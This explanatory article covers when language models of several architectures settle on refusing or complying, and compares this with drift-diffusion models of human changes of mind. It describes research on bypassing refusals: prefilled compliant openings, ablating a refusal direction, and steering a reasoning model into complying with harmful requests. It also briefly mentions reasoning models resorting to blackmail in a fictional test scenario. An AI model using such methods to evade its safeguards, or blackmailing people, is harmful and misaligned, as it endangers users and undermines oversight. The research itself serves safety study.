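# When language models that generate in steps commit to refusing or complying, and whether they reverse

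## How models generate text in steps, and where a refusal could be decided

A language model is a neural network that produces text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train chat models to comply with users' requests but to refuse some, chiefly those that would help someone cause harm. Models write an answer in steps. Most add one token at a time, while others start with blank or scrambled text and improve it over several passes. The choice between refusing and complying could occur at any of these steps, so the possible decision points depend on how the model generates text.

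Some developers publish their reasons for wanting refusals. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) presented a section meant to cover every reason for refusing a user or developer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, lists harm minimization among five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that, under this value, a model should stay within fixed safety limits and weigh the expected consequences of its actions.

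A model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents in the main phase of training, and learns to refuse in later training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers have it imitate example answers, some of them refusals. In preference-based training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the kinds of answers people prefer.

### One token at a time

Most chat models are autoregressive. They treat the probability of a text $x$ of $L$ tokens as a product, with one factor for each token:

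$$p(x) = p(x^1)\prod_{i=2}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})$$

Each factor is the chance of a token given everything before it, including the prompt. The model computes these chances for the possible next tokens, a sampler (the procedure that turns predictions into text) picks one of them and appends it, and the cycle repeats. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, a page for developers, describes error correction under autoregression as "Static; cannot revise past tokens". A model can write that it has reconsidered, but the earlier words remain in the text and continue to influence what follows.

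Such a model could commit to refusing or complying at the end of the prompt, when it has processed the whole request but written nothing, or in the first few words of its answer. It could also reverse mid-answer, though for a long time safety training did little to encourage this.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* how much a refusal depends on the first few words of the answer. They gave 330 harmful requests to two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT, and found that about 96 percent of the answers opened with the same one or two stock phrases. They then took the base versions, which had no safety training, and started each answer with a few words of refusal. The share of harmful outputs from the Llama base model fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the words used. Safety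 training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a refusing first phrase likely, because ordinary text that opens with a refusal tends to continue as one.

Qi and colleagues also measured where in an answer safety training had changed the model's predictions. For each token in a set of harmful answers, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between a safety-trained model and its base version. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterward, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment. The safety-trained model was vulnerable when an answer was already several tokens into complying. The chance of a harmful continuation rose from near zero to more than half as that compliant opening grew longer.

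They attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers do not start helping with a harmful request and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own samples, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what the model would have written after a different opening.

These results describe models from 2023 and 2024, and training methods have since changed. Qi and colleagues extended the effect deeper into the response by adding training examples that begin with harmful text and then turn to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method and measures how strongly it suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses. Averaged over three models, mean suppression between token positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under a standard preference method. Shallowness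 therefore results from particular training methods and is not inevitable in autoregressive models.

The finding made timing a research question. If safety training acts mostly on an answer's opening, one would expect the outcome to settle there. When a model writes only the answer, from front to back, the opening is also the earliest part of generation. This is not true of reasoning models, which write a long stretch of text before the answer, or of diffusion models, which do not write from front to back.

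### Reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model is an autoregressive model that has learned to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before its final answer. One set of special markers closes the user's request, and another closes the reasoning. Sampling works exactly as before, but the first tokens the model writes now belong to the reasoning, and the answer may begin hundreds of tokens later.

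When a model reasons before answering, there are more points at which a refusal could be decided. The outcome might already be fixed at the end of the prompt, in which case the reasoning only elaborates on it. It might depend on something in the middle of the reasoning, such as a guess about the user's purpose or a remark about a rule. It might also be decided as the model moves from reasoning to answering, when it turns considerations on several sides into a single reply. The first words of the answer can still lead to either refusal or compliance, since nothing in the procedure forces the answer to agree with the reasoning.

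A model of this kind cannot erase its reasoning. It changes course by adding text that contradicts what it wrote earlier, and both versions remain in the context, where they can influence later tokens.

### Filling in blanks

Masked diffusion models begin with an answer made entirely of blanks, or mask tokens. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch. LLaDA learned to predict the missing tokens in texts that had a random share blanked out, anywhere from none of the text to all of it. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second widely studied masked diffusion model, whose training started from the weights of an autoregressive model, Qwen2.5. Both models use the whole passage, on both sides of a blank, to predict the missing token.

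Generation runs through a number of denoising steps. In each step the model predicts a token for every position, the sampler accepts some of the predictions at positions that are still blank, and the rest stay blank for the next step. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, write the rule as follows, with steps counting down from $T$ to 0:

$$x_{t-1}^{i} = \begin{cases} \hat{x}_0^{i}, & i \in C_t \\ x_t^{i}, & i \notin C_t \end{cases}$$

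Here $x_t^i$ is the token or blank at position $i$ before the step, $\hat{x}_0^i$ is the model's most probable token for that position, and $C_t$ is the set of blank positions that the sampler fills in this step. Since $C_t$ contains only blank positions, a position that already holds a token keeps it.

The sampler can in principle choose $C_t$ at random, but LLaDA usually accepts the predictions with the highest probability. Nie and colleagues call this low-confidence remasking. The sampler provisionally fills every blank, then blanks the least certain of the new tokens again. The name can mislead because the sampler does not remask tokens from earlier steps, which it gives a confidence of 1.

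This toy example, with invented probabilities, applies the rule to an answer with six positions. The sampler fills two blanks in each of three steps.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Prediction for position 2 during the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | _ | _ | _ | _ | _ | _ | |
| After step 1 | I | _ | _ | _ | _ | . | "can" 0.50, "cannot" 0.45 |
| After step 2 | I | _ | help | with | _ | . | "cannot" 0.60, "can" 0.38 |
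| After step 3 | I | cannot | help | with | that | . | "cannot" 0.85, "can" 0.14 |

After two steps, the visible words fit a refusal and an offer of help equally well. The sampler fills in the second word, which distinguishes the two, last. Before then, the model's top prediction for that word switches from "can" to "cannot", although the sampler hasn't changed any accepted tokens. A masked model can therefore shift from complying toward refusing, or the reverse, while the deciding positions are still blank.

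If the sampler had accepted "cannot" in the first step, no later step could have removed it. That still would not guarantee a refusal, since "I cannot wait to help." also fills six positions. Accepting a refusal word and settling on a refusal are separate events, even if they often coincide in practice.

A refusal could therefore be decided at any denoising step, or at the end of the prompt, which the model processes before it fills in any tokens. A token's position in the answer does not determine the step at which it is filled in, so Wang and colleagues study refusal by both step and position. LLaDA can also divide an answer into blocks and finish them from left to right, in which case step and position are partly linked, because the early steps can fill only positions near the front.

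### Replacing words already accepted

The other main form of diffusion, called uniform diffusion, uses random tokens instead of blanks. In training, some tokens in a text are replaced with tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, and the model learns to recover the original. No special symbol marks the replacements, so any token might be wrong, including one the model generated itself.

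In June 2026, Google released an open model of this kind, DiffusionGemma, converted from its autoregressive Gemma 4. In *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) compare autoregressive generation to a typewriter and the new model's method to a printing press that stamps a whole block at once. They describe the model as experimental and acknowledge that its output is lower quality than standard Gemma 4's.

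Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a sampler that begins with a canvas of 256 random tokens. At each step, the model predicts a distribution over tokens for every position, and the sampler draws one candidate from each. It then ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a single token has all the probability. Starting with the most certain position, it accepts candidates as long as the entropies of those already accepted total no more than 0.1. This limit is strict, since one position split 98 to 2 between two words nearly reaches it (using natural logarithms). Every position whose candidate is not accepted receives a new random token.

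The ranking covers the entire canvas at every step, and acceptance in one step gives a token no protection in the next. The same toy answer might develop like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | lamp | seven | of | blue | tax | green |
| After step 1 | I | can | rope | nine | under | . |
| After step 2 | I | moss | help | with | salt | . |
| After step 3 | I | cannot | help | with | that | . |

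In step 1, the sampler accepts "can". In step 2, the model's prediction for that position is split between "can" and "cannot", which raises the entropy, so the sampler rejects the position and fills it with a random word. In step 3, the model predicts "cannot" with high confidence. A replacement can also happen in a single step, if the model assigns high probability to a different word and the sampler draws it. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* states that accepted tokens can still be revised within a canvas, so O'Donoghue and Flennerhag's phrase "locking in correct tokens" is imprecise. How often these revisions affect a refusal has to be measured.

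The sampler stops revising a canvas when the average entropy across it is at most 0.005 and the most probable token at every position is the same as in the previous step. If this doesn't happen sooner, it stops after 48 steps. In Google DeepMind's tests, it took about 12 steps on average. The finished canvas then becomes a permanent part of the context, and the next canvas starts from new random tokens.

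So within a canvas, the model could settle on refusing or complying at any step and could later reverse. Between canvases, DiffusionGemma behaves like an autoregressive model that writes 256 tokens at a time. A short refusal fits into one canvas. The model also has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before the reply. When that reasoning fills whole canvases, it is fixed by the time the answer starts, like any other chain of thought.

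### Looking inside the model

Researchers look at activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to a prediction, because the visible text shows only part of this process. In the masked example, the prediction for position 2 changed without any sign of it in the visible text, and an autoregressive model at the end of a prompt has not yet produced any text. A transformer, the type of network behind all the models above, keeps a long list of numbers for each token position and passes the list through a stack of layers that each add to its values. In an autoregressive model, a position can draw only on those before it, so the tokens at the end of the prompt are the first to have the full request available. In a masked diffusion model, every position can draw on all the others, and each denoising step produces a new set of activations.

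A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from these numbers. It is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. To build one, researchers record activations from many examples, label each example for the property, fit the weights and test the probe on examples they held back. For example, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through a response, the template tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. Activations at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless text well, and better the further the response had run, whereas activations at the last ordinary token gave a much weaker signal. That probe detected harmfulness, which is a different property from whether the model is about to refuse. A successful probe for either property shows that the information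 is present in the activations, but not that the model acts on it.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information inside the model and observing the output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for refusal in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions at a chosen layer and at a token just after the instruction, then subtracted the same average for 128 harmless instructions. The resulting vector is the refusal direction. When they removed the component along this direction from every activation, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. These interventions tied the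 direction to refusal, which the subtraction alone could not have done because the two sets of prompts differ in harmfulness as well as in the answers they receive.

Researchers still dispute whether one direction is enough. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and finds a distinct direction for each. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026) still treats the number of directions as unclear. Regardless of the number, researchers can study timing by steering a model toward or away from refusal at a chosen moment and checking whether this still has an effect.

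The method also works, with complications, on models that generate in longer or more unusual ways. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. Steering with a direction taken from the end of the prompt produced compliance in 39 percent of cases when the original chain of thought was kept, and in 94 percent when the model wrote a new one under the same steering. In this one model, then, the refusal depends partly on the written reasoning.

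Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a refusal direction in LLaDA too, and could extract it even from template tokens before the user's request. This would not work in an autoregressive model, because its activations at those tokens are the same whatever the user asks. Steering had its largest effect in the early denoising steps. The direction did not transfer reliably to an autoregressive Llama model, so researchers have to find it separately for each architecture.

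## The drift-diffusion model and the psychology of changing one's mind

The drift-diffusion model describes how people choose between two options when their evidence is noisy. "Diffusion" here means a random walk of evidence and is unrelated to diffusion language models. Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, call the model the most widely used of its kind. It precisely defines making a decision, and an extended form also defines reversing one, though a language model that refuses a request may not work the same way.

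### A random walk between two bounds

Consider a person who watches a cloud of moving dots and has to judge whether it drifts left or right. Many of the dots jump about at random, so a brief glimpse can mislead. In the model, the person keeps a running total of the evidence, $x$, which rises when a glimpse favors right and falls when it favors left. Over a short time $dt$, the total changes by

$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

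The drift, $v$, is the average rate at which evidence builds up. It is positive when the dots move right, negative when they move left, and further from zero when the direction is easier to see. The other term is noise, where $dW$ is a random step with mean zero and variance $dt$, and $s$ sets its scale. The person chooses right if $x$ reaches the upper bound, $+a$, first, and left if it reaches the lower bound, $-a$, first. The walk starts at zero if the person has no prior leaning, and closer to the upper bound if they expect the dots to move right.

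Howard and colleagues explain how this relates to a statistical test that Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. After each observation, the tester works out how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other, adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total, and stops when the total reaches a preset level. A bound therefore stands for a required degree of certainty. Suppose that $s = 1$ and that the drift is equally likely to be $+v$ or $-v$. A total of $x$ then means that the odds are $e^{2vx}$ to 1 in favor of right. At the upper bound these odds are $e^{2va}$ to 1, which gives the accuracy of the choice. The mean decision time has a similarly short formula:

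$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2va}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(va)$$

The drift $v$ describes how clear the evidence is, and the bound $a$ describes how much of it the person needs before deciding. With $v = 0.5$ and $a = 1$, the person is right 73 percent of the time and takes 0.92 units of time on average. Doubling the bound to 2 raises accuracy to 88 percent but more than triples the mean time, to 3.05. Doubling the drift instead, with the bound still at 1, gives the same 88 percent accuracy in a mean time of 0.76.

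Real reaction times are longer than these decision times. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* divides a reaction time into the time needed to register the stimulus, to decide, and to carry out the response. Researchers usually combine the first and last of these into the non-decision time. It has to be subtracted to get the decision time, but it also matters because evidence that reaches the eye during this period arrives too late to affect the choice.

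The basic model does not allow for a change of mind, because the decision ends once $x$ reaches a bound and nothing that comes later affects it.

### Reversals after the dots have gone

In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) recorded people reversing decisions they had just made. Three participants judged the direction of moving dots and answered by moving a handle to a left or right target. The dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting place, so participants saw nothing new during the movement. On some trials, the hand still set off toward one target, then changed course and finished at the other.

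The researchers counted a change of mind when the hand's path swept out an area of more than 0.1 square centimeters on the side away from the final target. To check that this rule did not count clumsy movements, they also tested two people with dots that all moved in the same direction. Only 2 of those 400 trials met the criterion, and both were obvious lapses.

In the main experiment, each participant completed 1,500 test trials, and the share of dots moving together varied from none to 51.2 percent. Resulaj and colleagues report how often participants reversed at each level of difficulty, but not overall. Most reversals corrected an error, and all three participants were more accurate at the end of their movements than at the start. Corrections were most common at intermediate difficulty, because stronger motion provides more late evidence to overturn a mistake but also leads to fewer mistakes.

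Resulaj and colleagues explain this result by the non-decision time, which they estimated at 300 to 400 milliseconds. When a person commits to an answer, the brain has not yet processed the last part of the display. That evidence comes through while the hand is already moving, so the person can use it only to revise the choice.

They could test this idea because the dots moved partly at random, so the display sometimes contained more leftward or rightward motion than usual. Early fluctuations tended to favor the initial choice, whereas those in the last few hundred milliseconds had little bearing on it. On trials with a reversal, however, the late fluctuations favored the final choice. Neither rethinking what they had already seen nor an initial slip of the hand would explain why participants' reversals followed the last moments of the display. In a further experiment, participants had to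 start moving at a beep, so they did not control the timing of their first choice, and the same pattern appeared.

Resulaj and colleagues extended the drift-diffusion model to fit these results. After $x$ reaches one of the original bounds, it keeps moving as the remaining evidence comes in. They added a time limit and a change bound, which lies on the opposite side of zero from the bound reached first. If $x$ reaches the change bound before time runs out, the person changes their mind. Otherwise, the initial choice stands.

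According to the fitted values, for these people to change their minds, the evidence total had to return to zero and then move past it by about half to nearly all of the distance from zero to an original bound. Two participants used all the evidence still being processed, and the third used about two-thirds of it.

Resulaj and colleagues don't offer this as a theory of every change of mind. They expect a more elaborate model to be needed when a person retrieves something from memory or adopts a different standard for deciding.

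### Why the change bound lies beyond zero

In the earlier example, with $v = 0.5$ and $a = 1$, the dots are moving right. Suppose that 0.4 time units of evidence are still being processed when the person chooses, and that the change bound lies 0.5 beyond zero. To reverse a wrong choice of left, the accumulated evidence must move from $-1$ to $+0.5$. To reverse a correct choice of right, it must move from $+1$ to $-0.5$. Both distances are 1.5, but only the first is in the direction of the drift.

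The chance of covering a distance $d$ within a time $T$, when the drift toward the change bound is $u$, is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{uT-d}{\sqrt{T}}\right) + e^{2ud}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-d-uT}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For wrong choices, $u = 0.5$ and the chance of a reversal is 3.6 percent. For right choices, $u = -0.5$ and it is 0.8 percent. Since right choices are 2.7 times as common as wrong ones, the benefit is smaller than this contrast suggests. Out of 10,000 choices, about 97 reversals correct an error and 59 spoil a correct answer, so accuracy rises from 73.1 to 73.5 percent.

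A lower change bound might do better because it would let the person correct more errors. The table compares the example with two other rules on the same evidence.

| Rule for reversing | Errors corrected per 10,000 choices | Correct answers spoiled per 10,000 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse on reaching a change bound 0.5 beyond zero | 97 | 59 | 38 |
| Reverse on reaching a change bound at zero | 488 | 488 | 0 |
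| Wait for all the evidence, then follow the sign of $x$ | 277 | 211 | 66 |

With the change bound at zero, the person reverses on almost 10 percent of trials and gains nothing, because the odds are even at $x = 0$ and the new choice is no more likely to be correct than the old one. *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models* shows that a decision's probability of being correct is always 0.5 when the accumulated evidence is zero. With the bound at 0.5 beyond zero, the odds are $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65 to 1, in favor of the new choice, so about 62 percent of the reversals are corrections.

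Waiting for all the evidence gives the most accurate final choices. Resulaj and colleagues rejected this strategy as a description of their participants because it predicts more reversals than they observed and places them all at the end of the available evidence, whereas some hands turned early. In the example, a change bound 0.5 beyond zero achieves more than half of the possible gain in accuracy with about a third as many reversals. That trade-off is reasonable if each reversal takes time or effort, as turning a moving arm around does. The example's rates are low because it allows little late evidence. The fitted values for Resulaj's participants imply four to six times as much late evidence, relative to their original bounds.

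### The cost of reversing, and how often people do it

Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014), in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, tested whether effort discourages reversals. Four people did the moving-dot task with the distance between the two targets varied. A virtual wedge at the start made them pass to one side or the other, so their first choice was unambiguous. When the targets were close together, participants reversed on 1 to 5 percent of trials. Three of the four reversed less often when the targets were far apart, and the largest reduction was about 90 percent. A force that resisted movement between the targets had no significant effect, perhaps because it was too weak.

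Participants made their initial choices with much the same speed and accuracy in every condition, so the extra effort changed what they did after choosing, not how carefully they first chose. It is less clear which part of the process changed. In the abstract, Burk and colleagues attribute the drop in reversals to a higher change bound and a shorter time limit. But in the detailed results, people used a lower change bound when the targets were farthest apart, and reversed less only because they stopped considering evidence sooner. Burk and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which explanation is right, because a higher bound and a shorter limit can produce the same number of reversals.

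Time pressure also affects how often people reverse. When Resulaj and colleagues asked two participants to respond more slowly, the participants made more accurate initial choices and reversed less often. Burk and colleagues avoided pushing for speed, and they think this is why their participants reversed less often than those in Resulaj and colleagues' 2009 experiment.

Reversal rates vary widely across other experiments. In *A Hierarchical Attractor Network Model of perceptual versus intentional decision updates*, people reversed their judgment of the dots' direction on 7.6 percent of hard trials and 1.3 percent of easy ones, and about 61 percent of the reversals on hard trials corrected an error. More errors do not always lead to more reversals. When the motion was weak, participants in *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* made about twice as many initial errors with four options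 as with two, but they did not change their minds significantly more often.

The highest rate of reversal comes from a task that kept the evidence on the screen. Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2022), in *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed*, asked people which of two flickering gray squares was brighter. Participants had 800 milliseconds to press a key. The squares then stayed visible for another 1.5 seconds, and participants could change their answer. They did so on 23.9 percent of trials, correcting an error on 18.5 percent and abandoning a correct answer on 5.4 percent, which raised their accuracy from 67 to 80 percent. Because they could use evidence that appeared after their first answer, this rate is not comparable with those from experiments in which the display disappears.

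### Confidence moves more often than the choice

A person can also become less sure of a choice without abandoning it. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* (van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues, 2016) measured both kinds of revision in the same task. As before, the dots vanished when the hand began to move, but the four participants now had two targets for each direction. The safe target won one point for a correct answer and lost one for an error, while the risky target won two or lost three. To earn the most points, a person should choose the risky target when more than two-thirds sure of being right. The participants' actual thresholds, estimated by fitting the model, were slightly higher, between 71 and 78 percent.

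The researchers used a version of the model with two running totals of evidence, one for each direction. The first total to reach a bound determines the choice. Confidence depends on the gap between the totals at that point and on how long the decision took. Time matters because the trials vary in difficulty and the person does not know how hard each one is. A slow decision suggests that the evidence was weak, so the same gap justifies less confidence.

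In the study by van den Berg and colleagues, all four participants changed their confidence more often than their choice of direction. They revised one or both on 2.0 to 8.8 percent of trials, depending on the participant. The participant who revised most changed confidence on 6.3 percent of trials and direction on 3.9 percent, with trials that included both changes counted in each figure.

Late evidence accounted for both kinds of revision. The final moments of the display had tended to support participants' choice when they became more confident, and to favor the other direction when they became less confident. The tendency to favor the other direction was stronger still when they reversed. All four participants reversed only when the evidence favored the other direction by some margin. In this model, doubt and reversal are therefore different degrees of the same process, and a person's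 confidence can fall a long way without the choice changing.

Recordings from inside the human brain provide some evidence that people continue to weigh evidence after choosing. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The patients used a computer mouse to judge moving dots, with no particular time pressure and the dots still visible, and reversed their choice on 9.6 percent of trials. Activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, tracked confidence before the decision. Activity in the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, continued to track confidence afterward. Activity before a reversal also resembled activity before an ordinary first decision, as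 if the patients were making a second one.

Goueytes and colleagues advise caution about the reversals because there were few of them. They found no significant effect when they looked only at recording sites whose activity resembled accumulating evidence. The change in hand movement could also account for some of the difference between trials with and without a reversal.

The apparent number of reversals can depend on which brain region researchers record from. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* estimates the running total of evidence as it develops, using recordings from rats, and counts a change of mind when the estimate crosses from one side of zero to the other. The estimate had to stay on each side for at least 50 milliseconds and reach a minimum size, so that small fluctuations around zero would not count. These switches were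 common in the anterior dorsal striatum and rare in the frontal orienting fields.

### Whether a strong first decision is harder to reverse

In the extended model of Resulaj and colleagues, a choice based on strong evidence should be no harder to overturn than one based on weak evidence, provided the two trials are equally difficult and both first choices are correct. Every decision for right ends with $x$ at exactly $+a$, whether the evidence accumulated quickly or slowly, so the walk toward the change bound starts from the same place with the same drift.

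Turner and colleagues designed their experiment to test this prediction. The brightness of each square changed at random every 13 milliseconds, so they could measure the influence of each frame separately. When the first frame strongly favored the initial choice, participants were less likely to reverse, and those who did reverse took longer. The brain had ample time to process that frame before the first response, so late-arriving evidence cannot explain the effect.

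They propose that the first impression acts as a snapshot that biases the drift for a second or more. A first frame that strongly favors one square makes later evidence count somewhat more for that square, both before and after the initial choice. They compared this account with two alternatives. A model in which the drift varied from trial to trial for reasons unrelated to the first frame predicted the opposite of what they observed, and a model in which the drift did not vary predicted no effect.

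Only five people took part in the experiment, two of whom co-authored the paper, and the analysis kept four, but most completed 5,000 trials each. Evidence from 200 to 400 milliseconds after the squares appeared predicted reversals better than evidence from the first 200 milliseconds, so the first frame was not the best predictor. Turner and colleagues add that the effect may be specific to simple visual tasks, or to tasks in which people know when the stimulus will appear. Their result is a good reason to doubt that every decision leaves the person in the same state, but not to give up the idea of accumulating evidence, which their own explanation retains.

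The first decision can matter in another way if the model is a race between two totals. The winner always finishes at its bound, but the loser may be close behind or far back. Burk and colleagues point out that the process after the choice may then start from an intermediate point that depends on the loser, so a narrow win takes less evidence to reverse.

Attractor networks depart further from the original model. Albantakis and Deco (2011), in *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making*, simulated 1,000 neurons, including one group that responds to leftward motion and another that responds to rightward motion. Each group excites itself and suppresses the other through inhibitory neurons. The network tends to settle into a stable state, or attractor, in which one group is highly active and the other is quiet. It behaves like a ball on a ridge between two valleys. Near the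 top, a small push can send the ball either way, but once it has rolled well down one side, only a very large push can bring it back.

In this account, a decision occurs when one group's activity passes a threshold, and a reversal occurs if the other group passes the same threshold within the next 380 milliseconds. Albantakis and Deco could match the human reversal rates only when the threshold was low and both groups received strong input. The network is then close to having a third stable state, with both groups fairly active, and it stays near that state for a while before settling. A reversal is possible during this delay because activity crosses the threshold before the network has fully settled. The network reversed twice in up to 1.6 percent of simulated trials, as people occasionally did in the experiments.

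The two theories differ on what commitment is. In the drift-diffusion model, a person commits on reaching a bound, and how hard it is to reverse depends on how far away the change bound is. In an attractor network, the choice becomes harder to reverse as the network settles, because the network's own activity reinforces whichever option is ahead. A decision can therefore strengthen over time without any new evidence in its favor.

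*A neural circuit model of decision uncertainty and change-of-mind* (Atiya, Rañó and colleagues, 2019) simulates a circuit in which uncertainty helps cause reversals. One group of neurons becomes more active when the decision is uncertain and feeds extra excitation back equally to both options. This briefly creates a stable state that favors neither option, from which random fluctuations can carry the circuit to the other choice. Without this feedback, the circuit still registered uncertainty but never reversed its choice. The result doesn't show that the brain uses the same arrangement, since other models produce reversals without it.

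Existing behavioral data cannot distinguish the drift-diffusion and attractor accounts, because both fit the results of Resulaj and colleagues well. Albantakis and Deco propose a test in which some dots move left and others move right at the same time. One display might have 10 percent of the dots moving right and 20 percent moving left, and another 30 percent right and 40 percent left. The difference is the same in both displays, so a drift-diffusion model that tracks only the difference predicts the same number of reversals for each, whereas the attractor network predicts more for the second. If the second display is also noisier, however, the drift-diffusion model predicts more reversals for it too. Experimenters would therefore have to hold the noise constant, or record from neurons and measure how much their activity varies from trial to trial. Extra noise should increase that variation,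 while stronger input to both sides of an attractor network should reduce it.

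## What it means for a model to have committed

In the drift-diffusion model, a person commits when the evidence reaches a bound. A language model has no obvious counterpart to that bound, so researchers define commitment by what they can measure. They may test whether an observer can predict the outcome, whether random continuations nearly all agree, whether an outside change can still alter the result, or whether the deciding words are already in text the model cannot revise. These tests can give different results for the same request at the same moment.

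### Four senses of commitment

The table gives an invented case for each of the four senses, where only that sense holds. The deciding words are the words in the final answer that normally mark it as a refusal or as compliance.

| Sense | What has to be true | A case in which only this is true |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | An observer can usually guess the outcome | 80 of 100 continuations refuse, so "refusal" is a good guess. An inserted sentence would shift the odds, and the answer has not begun. |
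| Locked | At least 95 percent of random continuations end the same way | 97 of 100 continuations refuse, but the text so far gives a reader no clue. Replacing one sentence would make most of them comply, and the answer has not begun. |
| Resistant | A particular outside change no longer alters the outcome | Continuations split evenly, and inserting a sentence does not shift the split. The answer has not begun. |
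| Fixed in text | The deciding words are where the model cannot revise them | The answer opens "I can't give legal advice, but", and half the continuations go on to give the advice. An inserted sentence would shift the split. |

Whether an observer can predict a model's outcome depends on what the observer can see. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses a second language model as one observer. It reads part of the first model's chain of thought and infers which answer that model will choose, without solving the question itself. A probe reads activations instead, so it may predict an outcome that a reader of the text cannot.

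A locked outcome is one the model will reach if left alone, but it may still be easy to change from outside. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, supplied different first sentences for a reasoning model's chain of thought and generated 15 continuations from each. Some sentences with nearly the same meaning led to opposite outcomes, with almost all continuations from each sentence ending the same way. Each of these sentences appears to lock the outcome, yet swapping one for another reverses it.

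How much a model's decision resists change depends on which change researchers try. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied reasoning models in a fictional scenario where they could resort to blackmail. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern had little effect. The researchers then had the model generate its own alternatives at the same points and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. If the researchers had tested only the handwritten sentences, the outcome would have looked settled. Resistance alone is also weak evidence of commitment, because an outcome decided by chance would be unaffected by persuasion too.

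Whether a model can still change words it has generated depends on its architecture. A uniform diffusion model can revise every word on its current canvas even many steps after it has become fixed whether the model will refuse or comply.

### The refusal probability

The locked sense is the easiest to define exactly. Let $s_t$ be the complete state of generation after $t$ steps. For an autoregressive model, this is the prompt and the text so far. For a diffusion model, it also includes which positions are still open and how many steps remain. The refusal probability is

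$$q_t = P(\text{the final answer is a refusal} \mid s_t)$$

when the model generates everything after step $t$ at random under fixed settings. Its value depends on those settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the sampler picks less probable tokens.

What counts as commitment also depends on how the answer is judged. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) ran four classifiers on each answer and, where they needed a yes-or-no label, counted it as a refusal if at least three classifiers said it was. Yamaguchi and colleagues used one evaluator that scores how substantively an answer complies on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that declines half of a request might count as a refusal under one method but not the other.

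To estimate $q_t$, researchers return to the saved state, let the model finish several times with fresh random draws, and calculate the share of refusals. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled this way token by token and looked for sudden shifts in the distribution of outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues worked sentence by sentence, regenerating the rest of the reasoning and the answer 10 times from each point.

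The model has to be free to finish its reasoning, because the answer it gives when researchers cut it off can be very different from the one it would have reached. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, demonstrated this with math problems. They took 90 points at which a small reasoning model already had the correct answer and inserted a sentence that asserted a wrong one. The model was correct in 32.2 percent of cases when forced to answer immediately afterward, but in 93.6 percent when allowed to continue reasoning, compared with 94.4 percent without the insertion. They call the forced answer the model's "commitment" and the forecast of its final answer the "verdict", so $q$ corresponds to their verdict.

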